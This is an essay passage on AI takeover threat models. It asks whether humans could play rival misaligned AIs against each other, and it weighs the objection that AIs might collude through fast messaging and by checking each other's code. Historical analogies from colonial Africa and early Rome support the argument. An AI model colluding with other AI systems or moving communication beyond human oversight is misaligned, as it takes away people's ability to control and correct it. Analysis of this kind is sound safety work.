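If there were many powerful AIs with different goals, humans might instead be able to exploit the divisions among them. AIs that did not share human aims would probably not share one another's either, so people could reward those that reported the others' plots, or cooperate with whichever AI offered them the most in return. AIs that cared at least partly about people might side with them against the rest.

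The usual reply is that strong parties often find it easier to deal with one another than with the weak. AIs could exchange messages faster than people could follow, and might learn to verify one another's promises by inspecting each other's code. European governments were bitter rivals in the late nineteenth century, but they still divided most of Africa among themselves. Yet some colonised peoples fared less badly than others, and their choice of ally sometimes mattered.

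Mohseni argues that competition might lead AIs to offer more for human cooperation, but an AI that cared nothing for people would never offer more than their cooperation was worth to it. If such AIs no longer needed people at all, they would offer nothing, however many of them were competing.

Rome's neighbours had mixed results from playing strong powers against each other. Naples got an unusually favourable treaty in 326 BC, when Rome wanted allies against the Samnites. The Latins did worse because they faced Rome and the Samnites together in 340 BC.
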